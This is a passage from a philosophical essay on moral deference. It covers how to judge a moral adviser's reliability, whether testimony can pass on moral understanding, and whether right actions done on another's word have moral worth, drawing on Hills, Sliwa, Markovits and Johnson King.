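A listener may also accept someone else's word that an adviser is reliable. Howell observes that most people come to trust scientists this way, and that at the highest levels of science only a handful of specialists can evaluate one another's records. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports that the vast majority of 4,087 philosophers surveyed in 96 countries vouched for moral expertise, believing that it exists and that philosophical training and experience help people acquire it. But outsiders can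 check some of what scientists produce by seeing that vaccines work and aeroplanes fly, whereas a chain of moral recommendations ends in someone's moral judgment.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Melanie's test shows how well Maggie answers questions like the 20 on it. It included no question about eating meat, because Melanie couldn't have marked the answer.

Much of what people know about morality is easy. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, notes that almost everyone knows the moral presumptions against deceiving or harming people and in favour of keeping promises. If Melanie's questions were like this, nearly every adult would do well on them, so the mediocre judge who gets only 70% right would be an unrealistic alternative. A more realistic one is a judge who gets 95% of easy questions right but does no better than chance on hard ones. That judge would be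 just as likely to score 19 as someone who gets 95% of both right. The likelihood ratio between these two judges is 1, so Melanie's odds would not change, even after a hundred more easy questions.

Cholbi also explains why the step to hard questions may be riskier in ethics than in physics. Physicists can disagree about theories while agreeing about what they observe. In ethics, the closest thing to observations is people's judgments about particular cases, and those are often what is in dispute when someone looks for a moral expert.

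Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, narrows the question by considering one virtue at a time. He counts someone as an expert if she judges a certain class of moral questions more reliably than the listener does, and the listener knows this. She doesn't need access to truths that other people couldn't discover. She may just have learned more, as parents have compared with their children, and that gap doesn't disappear as soon as the children reach adulthood.

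In his example, a man's poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. The man has a tiny flat and a baby. He could put his cousin on the floor, pay for a modest hotel, or ask a friend with more room, and he can't tell whether generosity requires him to pay for the hotel. He asks Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity. She says generosity doesn't require him to pay, and he believes her without seeing why.

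Sreenivasan says that to know someone is a reliable moral judge, a non-expert needs evidence that indicates reliability, that they can use, and that isn't itself controversial. He thinks clear cases of a virtue provide this evidence. Anyone who has the concept of kindness knows that it is kind to help an old lady across the street, so they can notice who does such things more dependably than others. Because unclear cases of kindness depend on the same sort of considerations as clear ones, he concludes that it is reasonable to trust the same person about those too.

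This is the best available argument for moving from easy questions to hard ones, and it seems convincing about Gina. But it is a little weaker than it looks, because the evidence is about how people act, and the listener wants to know how well they judge. Pierson and Gibert mention research in which professional ethicists were more likely than other people to believe in giving to charity but did not give more. McGrath answers with the example of doctors who smoke outside the hospital, whose medical knowledge nobody doubts. If good judges can behave badly, people who behave well may also be poor judges of hard cases.

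The argument also covers only part of morality. Sreenivasan leaves open whether there is a comparable way to identify people who reliably judge what is right all things considered, which often means weighing one virtue against another. If the host has also promised to repay a debt this week, Gina's generosity gives him no particular reason to trust her about whether the debt should come first. Many controversial questions, including whether to eat meat, involve this kind of weighing.

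A better test would use questions that were once hard for the listener. Pierson and Gibert quote a suggestion of McGrath's that does this. If the listener has often disagreed with an adviser, and has usually come round to the adviser's view after further reflection, experience or discussion, it may be reasonable for her to think that the adviser is more likely to be right about their current disagreements. An adviser who merely repeats what the listener thinks can't build up such a record. But an adviser who talked her round each time might only be persuasive. The record is stronger evidence if she changed her mind through experiences that the adviser had nothing to do with.

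### Mistakes in the listener's own answers

Every test described so far compares an adviser's moral verdicts with the listener's own, past or present. Agreement indicates reliability only if the listener's verdicts are mostly right and the adviser doesn't share the listener's errors. A slaveholder who tested advisers against his own moral certainties would have rated other defenders of slavery as highly reliable.

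Even a modest error rate can lead someone to choose the less reliable judge if she tests judges against her own answers. Suppose Melanie is right about 80% of her 20 questions, while Maggie is right about 95% and makes mistakes unrelated to Melanie's. They will agree on 77% of the questions, or about 15. An old schoolfriend with the same upbringing as Melanie might be right on only about 15 questions but agree with her on 19, because she makes nearly all the same mistakes, so Melanie would choose the schoolfriend over Maggie.

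Some evidence suggests that people's moral judgments contain errors of this kind. In *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, Rini discusses psychological work in which distorting factors influenced ordinary people's moral intuitions. Some philosophers reply that training makes their intuitions more reliable, but Dowding cites several studies suggesting that moral philosophers are as prone to biased decisions as anyone else. A listener and her adviser may therefore share some errors even if one of them is a professional philosopher.

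One way to avoid the problem is to judge advisers by how they reach their answers rather than by the answers themselves. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, starts with a person deciding how much to give to charity. She gathers facts, thinks about similar cases, looks for bias in her own thinking and talks to people she respects. She does this because it makes her more likely to be right. Moral philosophers do the same for longer, and they have training, a literature and colleagues who criticise their arguments. Lohmar concludes that they are significantly more reliable than the average person.

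A listener can verify most of these advantages without knowing the answer to any moral question, but people who have them still disagree. Singer proposes a similar list of qualifications, including logical skill, knowledge of moral theories and time to reflect. McGrath objects that an attentive student could meet them after one introductory course, and that professors who meet them to the highest degree contradict one another about all kinds of moral questions. If equally qualified philosophers split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong, so trusting one of them on the basis of qualifications alone is no more reliable than tossing a coin. Lohmar's argument is stronger where careful people tend to reach the same answer and hasty people don't.

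Lohmar also says that being better than average would not be enough if most people were so biased that they judged moral questions much worse than chance. Someone could then easily outperform them and still be wrong more often than right. He thinks our actual situation is better. This is reasonable, but a listener could hardly confirm it without relying on her own moral judgments.

### An adviser who often disagrees with common opinion

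These problems are most serious when the adviser is unconventional. Suppose common opinion is wrong about 6 of Melanie's 20 questions, Melanie accepts common opinion on all 20, and her adviser is right about every one. Melanie will give the adviser 14 out of 20, marking her wrong on the 6 questions where common opinion is mistaken. By the earlier calculation, that score makes the adviser about 650 times more likely to be mediocre than excellent.

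McGrath sees a similar obstacle for moral reformers. If a practice is wrong but widespread, many otherwise good people take part in it, and their participation is evidence that it is acceptable. Sherman tentatively thinks that there is nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but large majorities in an American opinion poll disagreed. He argues that if he treated everyone as an equally good judge, he would have to become confident that cloning is wrong. If he counted the judgments of past generations equally, he might even have to reconsider whether slavery is wrong.

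But a listener can sometimes find non-moral reasons to discount the majority. Sherman reports that McGrath came to accept one such case, in which the abolitionists had good reason to think that financial interests in the slave trade were distorting their opponents' moral judgment. People know from other subjects that money biases judgment, so the abolitionists could recognize this without an independent check on who was right about slavery. False beliefs can discredit a popular view in the same way, as racist claims about human differences did.

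Melanie could apply this to her own question. Most people enjoy meat, so they have an interest in believing that it is fine to eat it. This is a reason to give their opinion less weight, though they could still be right. Maggie has an interest too. She has spent most of her career on the moral case for vegetarianism, and she would lose a lot by changing her mind.

An adviser's intellectual tradition might also count in her favour. Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time about animals and John Stuart Mill about women, and both were utilitarians. When Pierson and Gibert ask whether this makes today's utilitarians more credible, McGrath says it does count in favour of their view, but a fair comparison would include the records of Kantians and virtue ethicists. It would also have to include dissenters whose ideas never caught on. People remember Bentham because later generations agreed with him,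 and have mostly forgotten the eccentrics who were wrong.

A listener can therefore find out whether an unconventional adviser knows the facts, has a stake in the answer, judges settled questions well and has previously reached conclusions that the listener later came to accept. An adviser who does well on all four counts deserves more weight than a stranger, and her disagreement is a good reason to reopen a question. But her record can't show whether her unusual answer to a hard question is an insight or a mistake, because a reliable reformer and a thoughtful crank could have the same record up to that point. To get further, Melanie would have to ask Maggie for her reasons. If Maggie's argument starts from things Melanie already believes, such as that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small pleasure, Melanie can examine each step, and the more of the argument she follows, the less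 she has to rely on Maggie's record.

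## What is moral understanding, and can it be passed on by telling?

If Melanie follows Maggie's argument about meat, she can check Maggie's reliability, and she also starts to see why eating meat is wrong, if it is wrong. Hills thinks people miss this moral understanding when they take a moral verdict on trust. Its absence can explain what is odd about deference only if understanding differs from the knowledge a listener gets by trusting someone, and if there is some obstacle to getting it the same way.

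### Hills's six abilities

Hills defines moral understanding largely by what a person can do. Call the moral claim p and the reason why it is true q. In Eleanor's case, p is "eating meat is wrong", and q might be "producing meat makes animals suffer badly for the sake of a small pleasure". The example has to assume that both are true, because nobody can understand why something is so if it isn't. To understand why p, a person must believe p, believe that q is the reason for it, and be able, in suitable circumstances, to do six things:

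1. follow someone else's explanation of why p;
2. explain why p in her own words;
3. conclude that p, or that probably p, from the information that q;
4. draw a similar conclusion, p′, from a similar reason, q′;
5. give the right explanation, q, when she learns that p;
6. give the right explanation, q′, when she learns that p′.

If p is about meat, for instance, p′ might be about fur, and q′ would then be the suffering of mink on fur farms.

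Suppose Eleanor's friend has told her only that eating meat is wrong. Someone asks her whether it is also wrong to wear leather shoes, eat mussels or eat a burger grown from cow cells. Her friend's claim doesn't mention leather. Mussels are animals, but she can't tell whether they are the kind of animal that matters. The burger is meat, so if she takes the claim literally, she would have to conclude that eating it is wrong, even though growing it may have hurt no animal.

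She can't explain her belief, and she has no reason that she could apply to leather as well as beef. But she might be able to follow an explanation if she heard one, or to conclude that eating meat is wrong if someone described a slaughterhouse to her. So far, she mainly lacks the belief that suffering is the reason, and on Hills's account that alone means she doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong.

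Now her friend adds that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer. Eleanor can repeat this when someone asks her why, and if she hears that pigs suffer on farms, she can infer that eating pork is wrong. She may still get the new cases wrong. Some mistakes would show only that she knows little biology, such as that mussels have no brain and probably feel nothing. To test her moral understanding, the questioner should supply such facts. If Eleanor then says that eating mussels and the burger is wrong for the same reason as eating a steak, she has only learned the words. With leather, she has to see that what matters is whether buying shoes adds to the suffering, not whether anyone eats the cow.

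In Hills's 2009 version, Mary, who has thought hard about vegetarianism, tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Hills says that Eleanor still can't work out what follows for fish, or for animals reared in better conditions. But an adult who hears that cruelty is the problem will usually guess that kinder farming is less bad, because she already knows a good deal about cruelty. How much Eleanor can work out from a reason depends on what she knew before she heard it.

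### Knowing why and understanding why

Hardly anyone denies that Eleanor can know that eating meat is wrong without understanding why. It is more controversial whether she can know *why* it is wrong without understanding why. Hills thinks she can, because Eleanor has learned the reason from Mary but can't yet use it. Howell objects that knowing why something is true also takes abilities. Hills answers that it may take fewer than understanding why does, and that if it takes as many, people probably can't pass on knowledge of why by telling either. This is a good answer, because her explanation of the oddity needs only the claim that there is something valuable people can't pass on by telling, whatever we call it.

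Ordinary speech doesn't settle the matter. In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett imagines someone who knows that faulty wiring burned a house down but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. This person might naturally say that he doesn't really know why the house burned down, or just as naturally that he understands why, since it was the wiring, but doesn't get how the fire started.

Lawler takes a middle position. To know why something is so, a person needs only the information that it depends on something else in a way that helps explain it. To understand why, she also needs information about the facts or principles that connect the two. On this view, Eleanor would need to hear something like "it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small pleasure". With that principle and the relevant facts, she could answer all three questions. But she couldn't tell from the principle how much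 suffering is too much, or whether it is wrong to eat a hen that lived well in someone's garden and died painlessly.

Hills also argues that people can understand something without knowing it. Suppose a school receives a batch of very inaccurate history books, and one pupil happens to get the only accurate copy. She reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks the pupil understands why he was evil but doesn't know why, because she got the accurate book by luck.

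Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, replies that the pupil has used her capacity for moral understanding, but using it doesn't guarantee success. Similarly, someone who looks at an apple-shaped box and thinks there is an apple in front of her has used her eyesight. If the box happens to contain an apple, her belief is true, but she hasn't seen an apple. Sliwa adds that it sounds contradictory to say that Jane understands why she ought to give to charity but doesn't know why. The psychologists Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, whom Sliwa cites, found no evidence that people attribute understanding more readily than knowledge when a belief is true by luck.

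Sliwa seems right about the pupil, but this shows only that understanding requires knowledge. Hills could accept that and still insist that understanding requires something more.

### Sliwa's alternative

Riaz (2014) argues in *Moral understanding and knowledge* that understanding why an action is wrong is just knowing why it is wrong. On this view, grasping a reason is one way of knowing it. This is hard to reconcile with the case of Eleanor and Mary, who both seem to know why eating meat is wrong, although Mary clearly understands it better.

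Sliwa therefore says that a person understands why something is wrong when she knows *enough* about why it is wrong. How much is enough depends on the context, just as a drawer can count as empty compared with one full of junk but not compared with a vacuum chamber. Sliwa measures how much people know by which possibilities they can tell apart. Mary knows that farming can be cruel because of crowded stalls, bad diets, the separation of mothers from their young or a terrifying journey to slaughter, and she knows which of these happen. Eleanor knows only that the animals suffer somehow. She doesn't know what is wrong with ordinary farms, so she can't say whether better ones would be acceptable.

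This fits Eleanor better than it fits Melanie, who already knows every relevant non-moral fact Maggie knows. If Maggie understands why eating meat is wrong and Melanie doesn't, Sliwa has to say that Melanie lacks some *moral* knowledge, perhaps about how an animal's suffering weighs against a person's pleasure. That is plausible, but it brings Sliwa's view close to Hills's. Both can say that Melanie is missing something, that the gap shows when she faces new cases, and that a single sentence from Maggie is unlikely to fill it.

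They disagree more sharply about whether people who understand must be able to explain themselves. Sliwa separates understanding why a particular act is wrong from the general capacity for moral understanding, which she identifies with the ability to know right from wrong. People can exercise this ability through reasoning, perception, emotion or imagination. Sliwa's example is Julie, who is kind and honest and does the right thing in every situation she meets. When asked why, she shrugs and says it's just the right thing to do, or that it would be unkind not to help. Sliwa thinks Julie has deep moral understanding, although she does badly on Hills's list.

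Julie is less of a problem for Hills's account than she seems. "It would be unkind not to help" is already a short explanation, and Julie handles new situations very well. Hills could accept less articulate explanations and still require the ability to handle new cases.

Sliwa's other example is harder to fit into Hills's account. George Orwell described walking behind a condemned prisoner in Burma and seeing him step aside to avoid a puddle. Until then, Orwell wrote, he had never realised what it means to destroy a healthy, conscious man. He saw something he had previously missed, without reasoning his way to it or getting better at giving explanations. According to Sliwa, even the most detailed testimony can't match what a witness perceives, so a person who has only heard about executions will usually know less about what is wrong with them. Still, Orwell's description conveys far more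 than the bare statement that hanging is wrong.

### Does understanding include caring?

On Hills's account, someone could seemingly understand perfectly well why cruelty is wrong and not care. In 2018 the philosopher Laura Callahan proposed that moral understanding also requires emotional and motivational dispositions. On her account, if Eleanor could answer every question about leather and mussels but felt no discomfort when she ate steak, she would not fully understand why eating it was wrong. Callahan thinks this explains the trouble with moral deference better than the older accounts do, because testimony can't transmit feelings and motives.

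In *Moral Testimony and Re-Conceived Understanding*, Slome (2021) objects that Callahan hasn't adequately shown that deferring gives people less incentive to acquire this richer understanding, and disputes that such understanding is distinctively important in morality. The objection about incentives is serious. Eleanor's feelings may lag behind her new belief, but someone who believes that her dinner involved cruelty has more cause to feel uneasy than someone who has never thought about it.

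In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and then raise the price. The manager knows this would be wrong and can explain why in detail, but he doesn't treat its wrongness as a reason not to do it. Callahan takes cases like this to show that moral understanding is partly a matter of motivation.

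Dishaw draws a different conclusion by comparing the ruthless manager with a weak-willed one, who decides that he shouldn't raise the price but can't resist the money. Both are badly motivated, but the weak-willed manager sees that he shouldn't raise the price, since doing so would be wrong. The ruthless manager doesn't see this, and Dishaw counts that as a failure to understand how a moral fact bears on what to do. Neither manager went wrong by deferring to anyone, so the comparison can't by itself explain what is odd about deference.

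Hills's definition leaves something out, which matters when we compare people who defer with people who think for themselves. Dishaw discusses Anna, a journalist who must decide what to tell her family about a dangerous trip. She sees that the truth would give her parents sleepless nights and that keeping it from them would mean lying. After careful thought she decides to lie, which Dishaw stipulates is the wrong answer. By Hills's definition, Anna doesn't understand why telling the truth is right, since she doesn't believe that it is. Yet she understands a good deal about her situation. A colleague who gave the question no thought, phoned a wise friend and heard only "tell them" would have the right answer but understand less than Anna.

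### Telling someone the reasons

Anna's colleague could have asked his friend for reasons. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that testimony can pass on knowledge of moral reasons as well as verdicts, and they note that Hills accepts this. She denies only that testimony passes on understanding.

The philosopher Stephen Grimm, whom Sliwa quotes, explains why more testimony might not help. Someone can accept on trust that the key to a proof is that one element is divisible by another. He can also accept everything he hears about how the steps depend on one another and still not see why the theorem is true.

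Sliwa replies that this overestimates how much listeners learn from what they hear. If a doctor says that a friend died of a lung cancer called "small cell carcinoma", another doctor can rule out several other kinds. A layperson who has never heard of those kinds can't rule them out, so she learns less from the same words. Similarly, someone who has never thought about disability and hears that a remark was "ableist" may learn only that it was bad in some way. Grimm's listener may therefore know less than the person explaining the proof, even if he believes every word. Sliwa thinks that after many conversations over several weeks, Eleanor could learn enough from Mary to understand why eating meat is wrong.

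Sliwa also thinks a person can gain understanding even when someone else does the difficult part of the reasoning. In one example, Samir has a bad feeling about his best friend's new boyfriend and doesn't know what to say when his friend asks for his opinion. He sees the case for honesty and the risk to the friendship, but he can't weigh them. Someone whose judgment he trusts tells him that the reasons for honesty outweigh the risk. According to Sliwa, Samir now understands why he should tell the truth.

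Whether he does depends on whether he could judge a variation of the case himself. Suppose the couple had already been married for ten years. If Samir would have to call again to find out whether that changes anything, he has been told the result of weighing the reasons but hasn't learned to weigh them himself. If he could work it out for himself, Sliwa's description seems right, but much of that ability would come from the thinking he did before he asked.

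Hills's main reason for doubting that telling can pass on understanding is that people acquire the relevant abilities through practice. One of Hazlett's objections, which concerns understanding in general and sets moral cases aside, is that these abilities may be results of understanding, not parts of it. For example, people can predict how a climate policy would work because they understand why the climate is changing. If so, a speaker might pass on the understanding, and the abilities would follow.

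The other objection is that some abilities don't take practice. The chef Jacques Pépin explains how to tell when meat is done by touching the thumb to the index finger and pressing the muscle below the thumb, which then feels like rare meat. Adding the other fingers one at a time gives medium rare, medium and well done. A cook who hears this can test a steak correctly on the first try. But she already knew how to press things and compare how firm they felt, so Pépin only showed her a new use for that ability.

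### Cooperative testimony

Boyd (2020) argues in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that moral testimony can work in much the same way. Boyd calls testimony predominantly deferential when the listener's own beliefs do little more than help her make sense of the words, and cooperative when those beliefs also play a significant part in explaining and justifying what she comes to believe or understand.

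In one of Boyd's examples, Sascha believes it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures because their lives matter more than the pleasure of eating them. When he orders cuttlefish, his sister Audrey tells him that he shouldn't eat them because they're really smart. Sascha can connect this to reasons he already has, so he understands why he shouldn't eat cuttlefish.

In another example, Sarah knows that hitting her sister is wrong because it hurts her sister, but she hasn't considered that her brother can suffer too. She hits him, and he cries. When their mother says that hitting him is just as wrong, Sarah applies the same reasoning to him.

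Boyd argues that in these cases the testimony is a source of understanding and not merely its cause. When a logic professor suggests a method of proof to a student who is stuck, the suggestion only causes her understanding. She finds the proof and would still understand it if she later stopped trusting the professor. But if Sarah came to distrust her mother's moral advice, Boyd says, she would lose her belief about hitting her brother, and her understanding with it.

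This is doubtful, because Sarah has just seen her brother cry. Once she connects his tears with her reasons for not hitting her sister, she no longer needs her mother's word, and her mother's remark has served as a hint, just as the professor's did. If she would drop the belief as soon as her mother took the remark back, she probably never saw why the belief was true.

Sascha still depends on Audrey, but only for a fact about cuttlefish. He is like the man who relies on a zoologist for facts about octopuses, and few people object to that. Boyd's examples show that a single remark can complete the understanding of someone who already has most of it, but not that anyone can get moral understanding through pure moral deference. Boyd leaves open whether purely deferential testimony is still a problem.

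### Transmission and propagation

In a 2019 paper, Hills distinguishes two methods of teaching. Transmission is ordinary learning from testimony and gives the learner second-hand knowledge, while propagation gives her first-hand knowledge. The logic professor's hint seems to be a case of propagation, since the student ends up with a proof of her own.

People can do this in ethics without stating a verdict. In another of Sliwa's examples, someone asks Julie how to deal with a quarrelsome relative at a family reunion. Julie asks how the quarrels usually unfold and who else will be there. Her questions draw his attention to things he had overlooked, and he sees a way to calm the relative down without upsetting everyone else. A teacher, or an AI adviser designed to prompt thinking, could similarly help Eleanor by asking whether eating beef would still be wrong if cows felt nothing.

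Some of the disagreement about whether testimony can pass on understanding is about what counts as testimony. Hazlett complains that philosophers tend to picture testimony as one person asserting something and another believing it. Explanations often involve comparisons, questions and objections. A father explaining his daughter's personality, for example, may refuse to call her either an introvert or an extrovert, and say that she steals the show at dinner parties but finds them exhausting. Hills is right that testimony rarely produces moral understanding in someone who had little to begin with, if it consists only of assertion and belief. But if it includes explanatory conversations, people pass on moral understanding very often, provided the listener does her share of the thinking.

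### From valuing understanding to refusing testimony

Hills values moral understanding because it helps people judge correctly in new situations, and because she thinks an action has moral worth only if the agent grasps the reasons that make it right. If she is right about both, it might seem that Eleanor should not have accepted her friend's verdict.

The value of moral understanding is a reason not to settle for second-hand knowledge, but it isn't a reason to refuse it. Before her friend told her that eating meat was wrong, Eleanor neither knew this nor understood why, so believing her friend can't reduce her understanding. It may even help her understand, because it is often easier to find the reasons for something once one knows it is true. If Eleanor had already understood why eating meat was wrong, her friend's agreement wouldn't have taken that understanding away, and it might have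 helped her keep her view when a clever dinner guest made her doubt it.

A defender of Hills could reply that people who already have an answer stop looking for reasons, so someone who can always get a moral verdict from others may get little practice in judging for herself. This is a psychological claim, much like Callahan's about incentives, and it needs evidence. Hearing the right answer can also help someone who has reasoned her way to the wrong one, because she learns that there is a mistake to find. A greater danger is that the friend is wrong. Eleanor might then come up with plausible reasons for a false conclusion and think she understands it.

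Hills accepts that some people should defer, and she compares moral understanding with temperance. A temperate person would have one glass of wine and stop. Some people who lack that virtue should try to do the same, because they can manage it and will come closer to being temperate. Others would fail. Likewise, some people should exercise their own moral judgment, perhaps with advice from a virtuous person, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

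A listener who couldn't follow the reasons, however well someone explained them, would gain no understanding by rejecting the verdict. The argument from understanding is stronger against people who, like Melanie, could probably have followed the reasons but didn't ask for them.

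## Does a right action done on someone's word have moral worth?

Immanuel Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give their customers the right change. One does it because it is his duty, and the other out of self-interest, since customers who catch him cheating will shop elsewhere. Both act rightly, but Kant thought that only the first man's action has moral worth, the credit an agent earns for a right action. He called the connection between self-interest and doing right "contingent and precarious". The self-interested shopkeeper would presumably keep the extra money if a tourist who was leaving that night overpaid him.

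Hills imagines another shopkeeper, who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. He may have good motives, but he doesn't choose the action for the reasons that make it right, so Hills thinks it has no moral worth either. If she is correct, the same is true of Eleanor's decision to give up meat on her friend's word and Sam's rescue of the drowning child after phoning a friend for advice.

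### Acting for the right reasons

This verdict relies on a recent account of moral worth that differs from Kant's. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, describes an action's moral worth as how far it speaks well of the agent, and holds that people deserve praise for doing the right thing when they do it for the relevant moral reasons. Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, defends a similar account, on which an action has moral worth if and only if the agent does it for the reasons why it is right. If giving the right change is right because it is fair to the customer, the shopkeeper's action has worth when he does it to be fair to her, even if he doesn't also think of it as his duty.

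The main example is Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who befriends Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck has absorbed the racism around him and believes that helping a slave escape is stealing. When he has the chance to turn Jim in, he lies to protect him, although he is convinced that this is wrong. Arpaly and Markovits both think his action has moral worth because he is responding to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping Jim right.

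Which reasons count depends on which moral theory is true. A utilitarian would say that Huck ought to help Jim because doing so produces the most happiness overall, but Huck isn't thinking about overall happiness. Markovits finds that her account has implausible results when combined with utilitarianism, and she counts this against utilitarianism rather than her account.

### The argument of Hills and McGrath

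Hills and McGrath both use this account against moral deference. McGrath, whom Sliwa quotes, says that it detracts from an action if the agent does it because she believes it is right but doesn't understand why. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* sets out a similar line of thought as a formal argument. In full, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. A right action has full moral worth only if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right.
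2. An agent can act for those reasons only if she understands why the action is right.
3. Pure moral testimony does not give her this understanding.
4. Therefore, a right action that an agent does purely on moral testimony does not have full moral worth.

Testimony fails to supply understanding only when the listener hears a bare verdict and understood little beforehand. Even then, the argument counts only against the moral worth of what she does before she sees the reasons. If Eleanor stops eating meat on Monday because her friend says it is wrong, and sees why when she visits a slaughterhouse on Friday, the argument applies only to the days in between.

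The step from acting for the right reasons to understanding why the action is right is weaker. By Hills's definition, a person understands why an action is right only if she believes that it is right, and Huck believes that helping Jim is wrong. If his action has moral worth, as the argument's own account of moral worth implies, he is a counterexample to this step, because he responds to the reasons that make his action right without understanding why it is right.

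Hills could deny that Huck's action has moral worth, or she could ask for something less than full understanding. Cunningham (2021), for instance, suggests that moral worth depends on the agent's knowing how to respond to reasons of the type that makes the action right. Huck may well know how to respond to a friend's humanity even though he couldn't explain himself. People rarely learn how to respond to such reasons just by being told what is right, so the amended argument still has some force against deference.

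But it may not apply to Sam. He can see that the child is drowning, and he already thinks it would be good to save him. He learns from his friend only that this matters more than the suit. If he then jumps in for the child's sake, he acts for the reason that makes the rescue right, although he couldn't weigh it against the suit on his own. If he jumps in only because his friend said so, and would just as readily have gone home on the friend's word, he doesn't act for that reason. Sliwa's description of the case leaves both possibilities open.

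Sliwa's engaged couple, who wonder whether they can fairly ask the wealthier parents for more money, are in a similar position. Suppose a friend tells them that asking would be unfair, so they don't ask. They are acting for the sake of fairness, even though they took the friend's word that asking would be unfair.

Johnson King (2018) argues in *Trying to Act Rightly* that the features that make actions right depend on further features, which helps explain why such cases are hard to exclude. An action might be right because it is fair, and fair because it divides benefits and burdens on reasonable grounds, which might mean giving most to those in most need. A person can care about fairness and still be unsure what it consists in. Anyone who thinks deference deprives an action of moral worth therefore has to say how much of this chain the agent must grasp for herself, and there is no obvious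 place to stop.

### Wanting to do what is right

Johnson King also rejects the account of moral worth that the argument starts from. A person can want to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, and can also care about the particular things that make actions right, such as honesty, fairness and other people's welfare. Philosophers often describe the first as motivation by rightness *de dicto* and the second as motivation by rightness *de re*. Many of them distrust the first. Michael Smith called it a fetish, and Markovits thinks someone who acts from it seems cold.

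One of Sliwa's examples shows why some philosophers doubt that a right action done on someone's word has moral worth. Ron is angry with Tamara and would like to kill her, but he isn't sure whether this is permissible, so he asks his rabbi. The rabbi says it isn't, and Ron believes him. If Ron then leaves Tamara alone because killing her would be wrong, he evidently wants to do the right thing, but nothing suggests that her life matters to him.

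In "Accidentally Doing the Right Thing", Johnson King defends this motive by comparing Huck with Finn, the stormtrooper in *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*. The stormtrooper helps a prisoner escape and, when asked why, says it's the right thing to do. Johnson King thinks the stormtrooper's action has moral worth and Huck's doesn't. She argues from a premise both sides accept, that doing the right thing merely by accident has no moral worth.

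To show what counts as an accident, Johnson King describes a dancer whose movements happen to spell out Gray's *Elegy* perfectly in semaphore, a system of signals the dancer doesn't know. The dancer makes every movement on purpose, but she renders the poem by accident because she has no idea that she is doing so. Huck likewise has no idea that he is doing the right thing, so Johnson King concludes that he does it by accident, and that he deserves praise for caring about Jim but not for acting rightly.

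According to *One Desire Too Many*, philosophers who argue this way misunderstand how moral worth relates to luck. The comparison with the dancer seems to leave something out, since she is unlikely to spell out another poem tomorrow, whereas Huck's concern for Jim would probably lead him to help another friend in danger. Johnson King points out that Huck's motive leads him to do right only in suitable circumstances, since it wouldn't be right to help Jim escape if Jim were a serial killer. But this is true of most good motives, and she acknowledges that wanting to do what is right also leads people astray if they have false moral beliefs.

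On Johnson King's own account, an action has moral worth if and only if the agent deliberately does the right thing, by trying to act rightly and succeeding. This version of Kant's view is much more favourable to deference than the account Hills uses. Sam wants to do the right thing, takes a sensible step to find out what it is, and then does it because it is right, so he doesn't do it by accident. Even the shopkeeper who gives the right change on someone's word deserves credit if he wants to act rightly. The account also implies that Ron deserves credit, which is harder to accept.

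Some philosophers think both motives count. Isserow (2020), in *Moral Worth*, tries to reconcile the two accounts, and Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, argue that more than one kind of motivation can affect an action's moral worth. A philosopher writing on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2025) defends a "dualist" view on which people deserve praise both for what they care about and for what they try to do about it.

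This gives the most plausible judgment of Ron, who earns some credit for trying to act rightly but none for caring about Tamara. It also shows more exactly what a person may miss when she defers. She can try as hard as anyone to do the right thing, but she doesn't learn from a bare verdict what there is to care about.

### Does the agent have to know that her action is right?

In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, Sliwa agrees that an action has moral worth only if the person does it out of a concern for doing what is right, but argues that the person must also act from knowledge that it is right. They don't have to know *why* it is right. So if people can gain moral knowledge from testimony, Sam's rescue can have moral worth, as long as his friend is a reliable source.

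Eleanor does worse on Sliwa's view, because Sliwa doesn't think Eleanor can learn the answer to such a controversial question from her friend. Even if Eleanor gave up meat solely because she wanted to act rightly, her action would have no moral worth. This is surprisingly severe, given that Sliwa is one of the main defenders of moral testimony.

Sinhababu (2024), in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, argues that knowledge is not necessary for moral worth. He imagines two people who text moral questions to a wise rabbi. One gets an answer from the rabbi, and the other gets the same answer from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone. Both people have a true belief and good grounds for it, but only the first has knowledge, because the second is right by luck. Philosophers call such lucky true beliefs Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who made them famous in 1963. Sinhababu thinks that if both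 people act on the answer, their actions have equal moral worth. Huang (2025), in *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?*, finds the example unconvincing.

In its favour, the two people responded equally well to the evidence they had. But their actions may still differ in worth. If the thief had given a wrong answer, the person who trusted it would have tried just as hard and done the wrong thing, and on all of these accounts only right actions can have moral worth. So luck can deprive an action of moral worth, and it may be able to do so even when the action is right. Even if Sinhababu is right, this may not help Eleanor, because she may lack good grounds for her belief if she knows how much thoughtful people disagree about eating meat.

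### Can someone's word make an action right?

Markovits accepts that a worthy agent acts for the reasons that make her action right, but thinks that testimony can be one of those reasons. As Hills describes the argument, what it is right for a person to do depends on her evidence. If a doctor has good evidence that a certain medicine will work best, she has good reason to prescribe it, even if it turns out to have unexpected side effects. When she tells a patient to take it, he has good reason to do so. If he takes it for that reason, and has the right sort of motivation, he seems to have done the right thing for the right reason.

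Similarly, if a reliable friend tells Sam to save the child, the friend's word is strong evidence about what he should do. On this view, it can also be part of what makes the rescue right for him, so he can act for a reason that makes it right even if he doesn't see why the child matters more than the suit.

Hills objects that the doctor responds to evidence about how well the medicine works, while the patient responds to what the doctor says. In a moral case, Hills would say that an adviser who sees the reasons and acts on them does something morally worthy, while a follower who does the same thing on the adviser's word does not. She doesn't see how Markovits could recognise this difference.

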